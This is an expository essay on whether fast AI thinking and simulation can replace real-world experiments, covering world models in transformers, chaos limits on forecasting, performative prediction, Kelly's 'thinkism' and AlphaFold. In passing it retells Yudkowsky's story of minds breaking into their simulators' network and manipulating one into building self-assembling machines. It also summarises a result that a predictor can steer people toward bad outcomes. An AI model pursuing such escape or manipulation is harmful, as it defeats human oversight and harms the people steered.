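Legal moves are weaker evidence than they seem that a model has learned to track a game. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the position and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is hardly ever full.

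The researchers therefore gave the networks a harder test, which checked whether they allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same corner when the passenger's destination was also the same. The shortest-route network scored only 0.10 out of 1. A second network, trained on 91 million random journeys through the city, scored 0.50. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by this second network's directions, it had streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over other streets.

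They then added detours. At each turn, the taxi had some chance of having to take a random legal street instead of the one the network had picked. The table gives the share of journeys that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest-route network | Random-journey network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

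The shortest routes in the training data average just under 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of journeys would include at least one. About the same share of journeys failed, which suggests that the shortest-route network usually could not recover from even a single detour. It had been trained only on routes without wrong turns. The random-journey network, trained on routes that wandered all over the city, coped much better. Recordings of people making coffee have a similar weakness, because they contain few mistakes such as dropped mugs.

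Later work found more information in the second network than its directions suggested. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could read from the network's internal activity which intersection the taxi had reached, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To check that the network used this information, they edited the activity to indicate an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network made the right final turn from the new position in at least one case. The network also tracked the direction of the destination. When they removed this information, it still chose legal turns but rarely reached distant places.

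The network had a good map but failed mostly because it lost track of where the taxi was on it. It represents thousands of intersections by overlapping patterns of activity, and when a journey has gone on unusually long and is still far from its destination, the pattern for the current intersection becomes weak. The pattern for another intersection can then take over, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but illegal where the taxi is. The researchers had trained the network on journeys that started nine moves from the destination, but the typical test journey started 32 moves away. Removing the interference between patterns cut the probability that the network gave to illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on the kind of failure.

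This is good evidence about the random-journey network, but that network had always handled detours fairly well. It does not show that the shortest-route network had a good map. Other networks may do better on the same streets. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large improvements from using 48 layers instead of 12, which gives the network more successive steps for computing the taxi's location.

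The difference between these faults matters for the speed claim. A model with the wrong map needs more or better data. A model that loses its place on the map can often recover with a new observation, as a driver does by reading a street sign. During a long simulation, however, the model has only its own predictions to work from.

### Planets without gravity

A second study tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law of gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated planets moving around many different suns and trained a network to predict where the planets would go next. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

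The researchers then gave the network a small number of examples of a new task, which was to state the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to

*m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*<sup>2</sup>,

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. A network that had already worked out this law would need only a few examples to learn the task. The network instead gave poor answers. When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that fitted its answers, they found a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

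The network could predict the orbits without learning about forces. The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so each followed an ellipse, and Johannes Kepler could describe such orbits decades before Newton explained them. The experiment shows that excellent predictions do not guarantee a model that works for other questions, but it does not show that networks cannot learn physics.

Planning often requires other predictions, because planners need to know what would happen if someone did something new. A model that has learned only the shapes of undisturbed orbits cannot predict what a spacecraft will do when it fires its engine. A language model could get round this by taking Newton's law from a textbook and writing an ordinary simulator, as a human engineer would. That works well where people already know the relevant law.

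### What a capable agent must contain

Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent that does well enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. This is true even if nobody designed the agent to have one.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot's grip sometimes slips when it lifts a wet mug. An examiner asks it to choose between two goals, lifting the mug 100 times with at most *k* slips or lifting it 100 times with more than *k*. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it picks "more than *k*" when *k* is below 20 and "at most *k*" when *k* is above 20, the examiner can infer that its grip slips about 20% of the time. By asking similar questions about every action in every situation, the examiner could build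 a complete model of the robot's world.

The original theorem assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about its situation, but an agent in a kitchen cannot see inside closed cupboards. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their world. It also shows that the agent can be somewhat less general, because goals that combine only two smaller goals are enough to reveal the model.

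The results from Manhattan are consistent with the theorem, which is about general agents. The shortest-route network was excellent at one task but failed when the task changed slightly, so it was not a general agent in that sense. If it could have handled detours, closed streets and passengers who changed their minds, its behaviour would have had to reflect the real map.

If the theorem applies to kitchens, then a machine that is as good as a person at kitchen tasks in general must already have a fairly good model of kitchens. Premise 1 of the speed claim would then imply part of premise 4. But the machine still has to learn that model from experience, and the theorem does not limit how much experience this takes. The accuracy that the theorem guarantees also depends on how capable the agent is. A machine that is only as good as people at choosing drugs may have a model of the human body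 that is no better than theirs, and people cannot reliably predict whether a new drug will work.

### How far robots have got with coffee

Robots can now do most parts of the coffee problem, but not reliably as a whole. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has worked an espresso machine and, in a separate test, followed instructions in unfamiliar kitchens, while Figure's Helix 2.5 has done other chores in strangers' homes. None of these tests required a robot to do the whole sequence of ringing the bell, finding the kitchen, finding the cups and making coffee with whatever equipment was there.

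The main difficulty for robots is now probably carrying out a long series of physical steps without an error that spoils the result, rather than knowing what to do. Helix 2.5 did far better with prior training on recorded human activity than without it, so earlier experience helps a great deal in a new home. A language model can also supply a sensible plan for making coffee, although its plans occasionally omit something obvious, such as bringing the car to the car wash.

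Helix 2.5 had an overall success rate of 56%. A robot that completes a ten-step chore at that rate succeeds at about 94% of the steps, if every step has to go right and all are equally hard. To complete the chore 99% of the time, it would have to succeed at 99.9% of the steps, which means cutting its failure rate per step by a factor of more than 50. In June 2026, World Labs wrote that the gap between an impressive demonstration and a robot that works reliably in a kitchen "remains vast", and objected that nearly all such demonstrations took place in tightly controlled laboratories. Figure's test is better evidence because it took place in real homes, and the robot still failed 44% of the time.

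Progress could be quick, because robots can share what they learn. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would record 8,000 hours of experience daily, about three times as much as Dreamer 4 learned from. An improved model could then be sent to all of them overnight. The recordings would also include many of the mistakes that are missing from videos of competent people. However, someone would have to let a robot that fails nearly half the time practise with their dishes.

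## Limits on simulating faster than events

Even a correct model can fail to produce a useful forecast before the event. The measurements it starts from may be too rough, the calculation may take longer than the event, or people may hear the forecast and change what they do.

### Errors that double

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. The system may follow exact laws, so that the same start always leads to the same result, but nobody can measure the start exactly. If the first measurement is wrong by δ and errors grow at a rate λ, the error after a time *t* is δ*e*<sup>λ*t*</sup>. The forecast stops being useful when this reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. That happens after a time

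*T* ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and errors double every (ln 2)/λ days. Suppose the error in a storm's position doubles every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who knows the position to within a kilometre and can tolerate an error of 100 kilometres can forecast about 13 days ahead. Measuring the position a thousand times more accurately, to within a metre, adds ten doublings, or 20 days. Another 20 days would require measuring it to within a millimetre. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* describes the horizon as depending very weakly on precision.

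The formula does not include the computer's speed, so once a computer can finish the forecast in time, making it a million times faster does not extend the horizon.

For weather, even 20 extra days is too optimistic. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a simple chaotic model in which forecasters could predict as far ahead as they liked if they measured the starting conditions precisely enough. In 1969 he argued that the atmosphere is much less predictable. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains the reasoning. Errors about large low-pressure systems double roughly every three days, but errors about individual clouds double faster, and errors about the eddies inside clouds faster still. The small errors spread to larger scales. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less, because the remaining errors are smaller but grow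 faster.

Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 kilometres wide in the best global models, and treat the air in each box as uniform. Palmer supposes that such a model, given perfect observations, can forecast seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes adds only three and a half days if errors at the newly included scale grow twice as fast. The next halving adds half as much again, and so on:

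7 + 3½ + 1¾ + … = 14 days.

Each halving takes about 16 times as much calculation, because there are twice as many boxes in each of three directions and twice as many time steps. A computer a million times faster could therefore handle five halvings, which would extend the forecast from seven days to 13.8. A second million-fold speed-up would add about five hours.

The same thing happens in turbulent fluids generally. *Predictability in the large* finds that the growth rate of an error in turbulence is proportional to 1/δ<sup>2</sup>. If the rate is *A*/δ<sup>2</sup>, where *A* is a constant, the horizon becomes

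*T* = (Δ<sup>2</sup> − δ<sup>2</sup>) / 2*A*.

When the starting error is a tenth of the tolerable error, the horizon is 99% of its maximum, so better measurement can add only the last 1%. The evidence for this law comes from simplified simulations of turbulence, and large weather systems may not follow it exactly. Palmer adds that nobody had proved that the full equations of fluid motion have a fixed horizon of this kind.

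### A month ahead, in hindsight

Lorenz's argument helped establish the common view that day-by-day weather forecasts can never reach much beyond two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged this view using GraphCast, an AI model trained on records of past weather. They ran GraphCast from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each forecast with the weather that followed. They then repeatedly made small adjustments to the starting data to reduce the error.

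The adjusted data cut the error of ten-day forecasts by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. Vonich and Hakim fitted the data to 32 days of weather for 61 of the starting times. These forecasts were useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard and had some detectable skill until day 33.

Nobody could have made these forecasts in 2020, because finding the right starting data required knowing what the weather was going to do. The experiment shows that such data exist, but not that instruments could supply them. In GraphCast, small errors double about once a day, so an error that keeps growing at this rate for 20 days becomes about a million times as large.

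The adjustments may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting data to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error on day four fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. A follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), left the starting data alone and adjusted GraphCast to fit each stretch of weather. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so one can't tell from the improvement whether the data or the model had been at fault. Vonich and Hakim then accepted changes to the data only when both models' forecasts improved. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%, which suggests that the remaining changes were mostly real corrections to the data.

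*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent AI weather models, like earlier ones, do not reproduce the very fast growth of tiny errors that Lorenz's argument depends on. If the real atmosphere has this fast growth, a model without it could make the weather look more predictable than it is. Vonich and Hakim answer that their forecasts matched real weather, so small errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly. Their result makes the two-week limit look less like a law of nature, but a faster computer would not supply the missing measurements.

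### A millisecond in a trillion steps

Some simulations are slower than the event they represent. To simulate a protein, a program calculates the forces between its atoms, moves every atom a very short distance and repeats. Atoms vibrate so quickly that each step can cover only about a femtosecond, or 10<sup>−15</sup> seconds. One millisecond of motion therefore takes

10<sup>−3</sup> / 10<sup>−15</sup> = 10<sup>12</sup> steps.

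A computer that performed a million steps a second would need eleven and a half days to simulate the millisecond, a billion times as long as the protein takes. At a billion steps a second, it would still need 17 minutes. Extra processors can share the work within a step, but each step can't start until the previous one finishes. To keep up with the protein, the computer would have to finish each step in a femtosecond, in which light travels only 0.3 micrometres, less than a hundredth of the width of a hair.

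Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, expects that simulating will usually take longer than real time when a machine is looking for new knowledge about the basic properties of physical things, because the simulation has to work at a finer level than the phenomenon of interest. Takahashi thinks simulations can run faster than events when they concern larger-scale behaviour that involves no new physics.

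A simulation slower than the event can still save time, because *w* in the formula for trial and error is the time a whole attempt takes in the world. For a protein, an attempt includes making a sample and setting up the instruments, which may well take longer than eleven days. The simulation also shows movements that are very hard to observe.

### Processes without a shortcut

People can often skip the steps of a process because they know a formula for the result. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a million takes 999,999 additions, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the total almost immediately. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram claimed that many processes have no such formula, and that finding out what they do takes as many steps as the process itself. He called this computational irreducibility.

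Wolfram's best-known example, Rule 30, starts with a row of white cells that has one black cell in the middle. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell below it in the next row takes the colour of the left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour. The column below the first black cell looks random. Wolfram suspected that finding the colour of its millionth cell takes at least about a million steps, but he had no proof, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling the question.

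A computer can get ahead of an irreducible process by performing the steps faster. Someone colouring Rule 30 by hand might need a week for what a laptop does in a moment, although both carry out every step. The computer falls behind only if the process is irreducible and also performs its steps faster than the computer can, as a protein seems to do.

The usual reply to Wolfram is that people rarely need to know every detail. Some questions are easy to answer even for Rule 30. Black can spread by at most one cell per row, so a cell 200 places from the middle must still be white after 100 rows. A kettle holds more than 10<sup>25</sup> water molecules, and no computer could follow them all. But a robot making coffee only needs to know when the water will boil. Heating a litre from 20°C to boiling takes about 335,000 joules, and a two-kilowatt kettle supplies 2,000 a second, so it will take a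 little under three minutes.

### Where the hurricane will land

Weather forecasting shows that a coarse answer can be both fast and useful. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes an AI model that learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of almost 5,000 storms. It produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, so it runs more than 21,600 times as fast as the weather. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. At the previous rate of progress, that gain would have taken about ten years.

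The model has also done well on new storms. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that in the 2026 season up to September 6, it beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of storms' paths by as much as 30% at five days, but was only about level with them on storms' strength. In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. According to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, Google DeepMind's model predicted from the start that the storm would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it made landfall.

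Forecasters had thought predicting a hurricane's strength required very fine detail about its core. This model uses data at 28-kilometre resolution, and Google DeepMind says researchers do not yet fully understand why that is enough.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that AI weather models in general can learn the average effect of small, fast motions on large weather systems without reproducing the rapid errors that spread through those motions. They attribute this to coarse training data, which leave the motions out. To test the explanation, they ran four versions of Pangu-Weather, which forecast in 24-, six-, three- and one-hour steps. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the one-hour version for only 2.0 days. Tiny errors also grew quickly in the one-hour version, much as they do in a physics-based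 model.

This comparison is not conclusive, because taking 24 times as many steps also lets a learned model's errors build up more often. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern in a much simpler artificial weather system, where they could add the small-scale motions to the training data. Networks trained on the complete data behaved more like the system itself but were about seven times worse at forecasting its large-scale motions.

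Coarse models can fail when the detail they leave out matters. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that AI models have trouble forecasting extremes unlike any in their data. Lowry reports that the European forecasting centre's AI model predicted storms' paths well in 2025 but underestimated their strength so much that historical averages would have been more accurate. The centre has since added a correction that cut these errors by two-thirds in tests on the 2025 storms.

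Running Google DeepMind's hurricane model a million times faster would barely improve its accuracy. It already generates 1,000 scenarios for each storm, enough to estimate a 1% risk to within about 0.3 percentage points if the model is right about the range of possibilities. After that, new measurements are more useful than new simulations, and they arrive only as the storm develops. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told AFP that individual models can change their predictions wildly from one run to the next (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). The centre's specialists decide which models to trust for each storm and also use live data from aircraft and satellites.

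### Forecasts that people act on

A hurricane forecast can change how many people are in the storm's path, but it does not affect where the storm goes. When people react to forecasts of prices, traffic or elections, their reactions can change the outcome that was forecast.

According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that affected the outcome. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can in principle allow for the reaction to the forecast.

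Suppose a traffic app forecasts a delay of *p* minutes on a bridge, and enough drivers avoid the bridge to make the actual delay

30 − *p*/2 minutes.

If the app forecasts a 30-minute delay, the actual delay is only 15 minutes. If it forecasts 15, the delay is 22.5. If it forecasts 20, the delay is 20, so the forecast is correct. The 1954 papers showed that such a self-consistent forecast exists as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, without sudden jumps.

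People's real reactions to a forecast may change abruptly. If every driver leaves the bridge once the forecast delay reaches 20 minutes, the actual delay might be 30 minutes after any forecast below 20 and five minutes after any forecast of 20 or more, so no forecast comes true. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think the 1954 result rarely applies for this reason. In other cases, more than one forecast would come true if it were made. If a trusted forecaster says that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, but a forecast that it will survive might also have come true.

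*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about prediction. It shows how to find predictors that influence social outcomes and still meet a strict standard of accuracy. But it also proves that a predictor can meet this standard while steering people towards the outcomes that give it the worst possible average error, so the standard alone is a poor guide to which forecast to publish.

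Economists met a related problem when they used models to choose policies. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that relationships in past data depend on how people behaved under past policies, so they may not hold when the policy changes. This is called the Lucas critique. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches expectations, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation. If people expect 2% inflation, unemployment is 4% in years when inflation is 4%. A model fitted to those years predicts that a government can keep unemployment at 4% by holding inflation at 4%. But once people expect 4% inflation, they allow for it when they set wages and prices, and unemployment returns to 5%.

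Running the old model a million times would give the same wrong answer each time. A better model would include people's expectations and how they form them, as Lucas recommended. That may work for a small change in a familiar policy. For something new, economists may have little idea how people will react until they observe the reaction, which takes months or years however fast the computer is.

Prediction is harder still when other people have fast machines too. A trading program that expects a share to rise tomorrow will buy it today, and so will its rivals, so the price rises today instead. Takahashi argues that the work needed to predict rivals often grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so a machine needs overwhelmingly more computing power to gain a secure advantage.

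### Waiting in real time

The Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues lists "real time" in a table of limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. The physical world runs at its own speed, and a machine must wait for the result of any experiment it cannot simulate precisely enough. Their examples are the weather, living organisms, economies and societies. They add that large simulations also take time, though less on faster computers.

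Other limits in the table add to the delay. Measurements have finite precision, which limits prediction. Building things and moving matter take time and energy, and no signal travels faster than light. The table also lists the limits of logic and practical computation, which apply to theorems as well.

Genewein and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. They list the weather among the things that may be too complex to simulate precisely, yet a model that runs thousands of times faster than the weather already helps forecasters decide whom to warn about a hurricane. The same model cannot predict whether it will rain on a particular street at noon in two months' time. With a new drug, it is often hard to know in advance whether the problem is more like the hurricane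 warning or the rain forecast.

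## Problems that need experiments

Nobody can simulate a patient well enough to replace a drug trial, so researchers must give the drug to patients and wait. Kevin Kelly thought that many of the problems people hope a superhuman machine will solve also need experiments like this. In a 2008 essay on his blog, The Technium, he called the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism".

### Missing data and calendar time

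Kelly did not believe that any intelligence could figure out how the human body works by reading every scientific paper in the world, because the papers do not contain enough data. "Thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data," he wrote. Marcus Hutter suspected a similar limit for any agent that thinks much faster than its environment responds. Kelly added that experiments on living things take "calendar time", meaning days, months or years, because a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace.

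Fast simulations did not change Kelly's mind. Someone has to test a simulated cell against real cells, and that test can go no faster than the real cells do. In the formula for simulation, B + N × s + C, he in effect expected B and C to stay large however small s became.

He also wrote that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would "know nothing new" without a collider. The history of the Higgs boson mostly supports him. Theorists predicted the particle in 1964, and experimenters detected it in 2012 with a collider 27 kilometres in circumference. The theorists' prediction was new and correct, but in 1964 they had no way of knowing it was correct.

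Another version of the essay, The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, adds that solving problems takes imagination and perseverance, which people can supply. This objection is weaker because machines can persevere too. Claude found its attack on seven rounds of AES after days of work on a problem it had initially given up on, although a person had to tell it to keep trying.

Kelly had "no doubt" that a superhuman AI would speed up science. He and the defenders of the speed claim disagree about how much.

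### Speeding up only the thinking

Let *f* be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and suppose that the rest goes on experiments. If thinking runs *k* times faster and the experiments take as long as before, the project takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*k* of its original time. It therefore runs

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little for a program if much of it has to run on one.

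| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If only the thinking speeds up, a project that is half thinking can go at most twice as fast, and one that is 90% thinking at most ten times as fast. Kelly suspected that thinking might be only a small part of science. If it is a tenth, instant thinking would make science only about 1.1 times as fast.

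The formula assumes that fast thinkers would run the same experiments as slow ones, which is unlikely. Suppose that simulation and better planning remove a share *r* of the time spent on experiments, and that building and checking the simulation takes a time *v*, measured as a fraction of the original project. Once thinking takes almost no time, the project takes

*v* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*).

If half of the project was thinking and simulation removes 80% of the experimental time, the project runs ten times as fast instead of twice as fast, as long as *v* is negligible. If *v* is a tenth of the original project's time, the project runs five times as fast.

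Kelly's point about checking simulations is that *v* is large. But many projects can use the same good simulation, so only the first has to wait for it, and the next hundred get the full factor of ten straight away. For a machine that already thinks very fast, *k* hardly matters, and further gains depend on *r* and *v*.

### Making more of the evidence

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that people leave much evidence unused. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first famous flight was in 1783. Craftsmen were making lenses at least 2,700 years ago, but nobody discovered cells until 1665. A better thinker might have made both advances many centuries earlier.

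The lenses also illustrate Kelly's side of the argument. Someone in the ancient world could have thought of using lenses to build a microscope, but they couldn't have learned that cork is made of cells just by thinking about lenses. Robert Hooke had to cut a thin slice and look at it under a microscope. Examples like these are also chosen with hindsight, since people forget many of the ideas that seemed as promising as balloons but didn't work.

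*Think Twice* gives a more precise example of how little data a mind may need. In one study, half of the people who saw a six-by-seven-pixel portrait of Napoleon recognised him, though the picture contained only about 168 bits of information.

But these people already knew what Napoleon looked like. Picking one face out of a million familiar ones takes only about 20 bits, because 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. Somebody who had never seen Napoleon could not have learned his face from 42 coloured squares. A mind can use a small amount of data to choose between possibilities it already knows in detail, but it needs much more data to learn those details.

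### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim about small amounts of data in *That Alien Message*, a story he published four months before Kelly's essay. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second. After about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, the flickering stops. People work out that the bits may form a picture of objects in five-dimensional space, and more pictures follow, one every ten years.

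The senders turn out to be rather dim beings whose computer is running the human universe. People learn the senders' physics, break into their network and persuade one of them to mix some vials sent by post. The vials contain the equivalent of proteins, which assemble themselves into tiny machines. This takes three of the senders' days, or half a billion human years.

Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein used his observations extremely inefficiently. He wrote that an ideally rational superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The machine would be seriously considering the theory, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

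He based this on a real limit, that one bit of data can on average rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Four million bits could therefore in principle single out one of 2<sup>4,000,000</sup> possibilities, and the central equation of general relativity fits on one line, so the amount of data is clearly not the obstacle. But Yudkowsky also stated a second limit, that a bit carries no information about anything it is not correlated with.

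The second limit matters most for the apple. A webcam might take 30 frames a second, with each pixel covering a millimetre of the scene. Three frames give three positions, just enough to calculate one acceleration to within roughly 10%. Checking whether the acceleration is constant requires a fourth frame. At the Earth's surface, Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity differ by about one part in a billion, so the film provides essentially no evidence for choosing between them.

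*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist, argues that a film of a falling apple would not even give a machine reason to prefer Newton's theory of gravity. Under Newton's theory, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other, but each moves only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (The post gives a tenth of that distance because of an arithmetic error that doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder. A machine that had seen only apples would find it simpler to suppose that things accelerate downwards than that an enormous unseen mass is pulling them.

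Physicists overcame this problem with equipment. Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between two objects using a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance, inside an enclosure that kept out the wind. The evidence for general relativity came from centuries of telescope observations of Mercury and from photographs of stars during a solar eclipse.

Commenters on the post defended Yudkowsky. One thought that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind that knew enough mathematics, so a superintelligence would have no reason to favor Newton's. Another suggested that apples and grass could not exist without chemistry and much of the rest of physics, so their existence is evidence about the laws of nature. The physicist replied that the apple and grass pictured in the post were computer graphics, made by software that used neither theory of gravity.

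The commenters may be right that a superintelligence would have general relativity on its list of possible theories, since mathematicians had developed the geometry it uses before Einstein needed it. But having the right answer on a list doesn't solve the problem. A list of every possible small molecule would include the right drug, but a chemist would still need experiments to find out which one it was.

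Even in the story, people depend on new data. The first picture leaves them with two rival theories, and they can't rule one out until the second picture arrives ten years later. The third forces a major revision of the equations. Before they can build anything, they also read the senders' physics papers, which report the senders' own experiments.

Yudkowsky was careful about what counted as evidence for his view. In *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* (2009), the LessWrong user SforSingularity cited a program that searched for conservation laws in data. A commenter objected that the researchers had told the program what kind of law to look for and had chosen a situation where that advice helped. Yudkowsky agreed and called the work "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

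### A thousand compounds in a day

*Think Twice* also argues that researchers could improve the experiments themselves by running them faster, running many at once, using less material and choosing more informative ones. The paper suggests that a higher intelligence might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one would from a thousand.

Those figures are realistic for some problems. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a day because the bacteria need time to grow. Testing the compounds one after another could take nearly three years.

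A cleverer chemist numbers the compounds from 1 to 1,000, writes each number as ten binary digits, and prepares ten tubes of bacteria. The first tube gets every compound whose first digit is 1, the second gets those whose second digit is 1, and so on. The next day, the chemist goes through the tubes in order and writes 1 if the bacteria died and 0 if they survived, which gives the right compound's number in binary.

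No intelligence could manage with fewer than ten tubes, because each tube gives a yes or a no, and nine such answers can distinguish only 512 compounds. The method works only if the compounds don't interfere with one another and only one of them is effective.

A well-equipped laboratory doesn't need the trick. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. It could test all 1,000 compounds separately on the same day. Better thinking or better automation can therefore cut the work from three years to a day, but not to an hour, because the bacteria still have to grow. A project that needs 50 rounds of tests, each depending on the results of the last, will take at least 50 days.

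In physics, making an experiment smaller can make it faster. *Think Twice* proposes replacing weights dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa with a grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from the 56-metre tower takes 3.4 seconds, while a fall of a hundredth of a millimetre takes 1.4 milliseconds, so about 2,400 of the small drops take as long as one from the tower. This helps little in medicine, because cells are already small and treatments have to be tested on full-size patients.

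Enrolling more patients can sometimes shorten a medical trial. Suppose a trial of a heart drug has to record 300 heart attacks to give a clear answer, and 2% of patients have one each year. With 3,000 patients the trial takes five years, and with 15,000 it takes one. However, the one-year trial cannot detect a benefit or side effect that takes three years to appear.

*Think Twice* cites the Second World War as evidence that extra effort can speed up research. It credits those six years with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers, and guesses that innovation went three or four times as fast as before. This is probably too generous, since several countries had radar before the war and the first jet aeroplane flew a few days before it began. But governments did build and test things much faster once they were willing to pay for it, so experiments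 can be done faster than they usually are in peacetime.

### What AlphaFold learned from

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold shows that a good model can replace many experiments. A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape in a laboratory often means growing crystals of the protein and studying how they scatter X-rays, which can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, usually within minutes or hours.

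In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million structures. They estimate that laboratories would need 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to match what it did in one year. That is 1,500 hours per structure, or about nine months of full-time work. Nearly two million researchers, about a fifth of the world's total, would have to work full time for all 80 years.

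In the enthusiasts' scenario that Kelly quoted in 2008, a superhuman AI solves protein folding for artificial proteins in a few hours. AlphaFold has made a large part of that scenario look much more plausible, though it is not a superhuman general intelligence. It has learned to predict a protein's final shape directly, so it avoids slow, detailed simulations of the atoms' movements.

AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from experimental results. Its training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 and held about 170,000 structures when DeepMind trained the 2020 version. At 1,500 hours each, those structures would have taken nearly 130,000 years of full-time work, while training the program took only a few weeks. The organisers of a 2020 competition checked its predictions against structures that laboratories had found but not yet published.

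Kelly was therefore right that the data had to come from laboratories, and only as fast as laboratory work allowed. But he underestimated how useful old data could be. AlphaFold has predicted more than 1,000 structures for each one in the archive, without anyone having to repeat the half-century of work that built it.

Few other subjects have an archive like the one used to train AlphaFold, with one kind of measurement, a standard format and a clear right answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AlphaFold mainly gives a protein's final structure, whereas experiments can reveal other properties that matter for drugs, such as how smaller molecules attach to the protein. If finding the structure takes 5% of the time needed to develop a drug, getting it instantly makes the whole project only about 1.05 times as fast.

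### A drug designed in eighteen months

Rentosertib is a test of how much AI can speed up the whole process of developing a drug. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs for no known reason and often kills. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target, TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from discovering the target to choosing a molecule to develop further. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* compares this with a typical three to five years. Part of the 18 months went to lab work, because chemists had to make and test candidate molecules.

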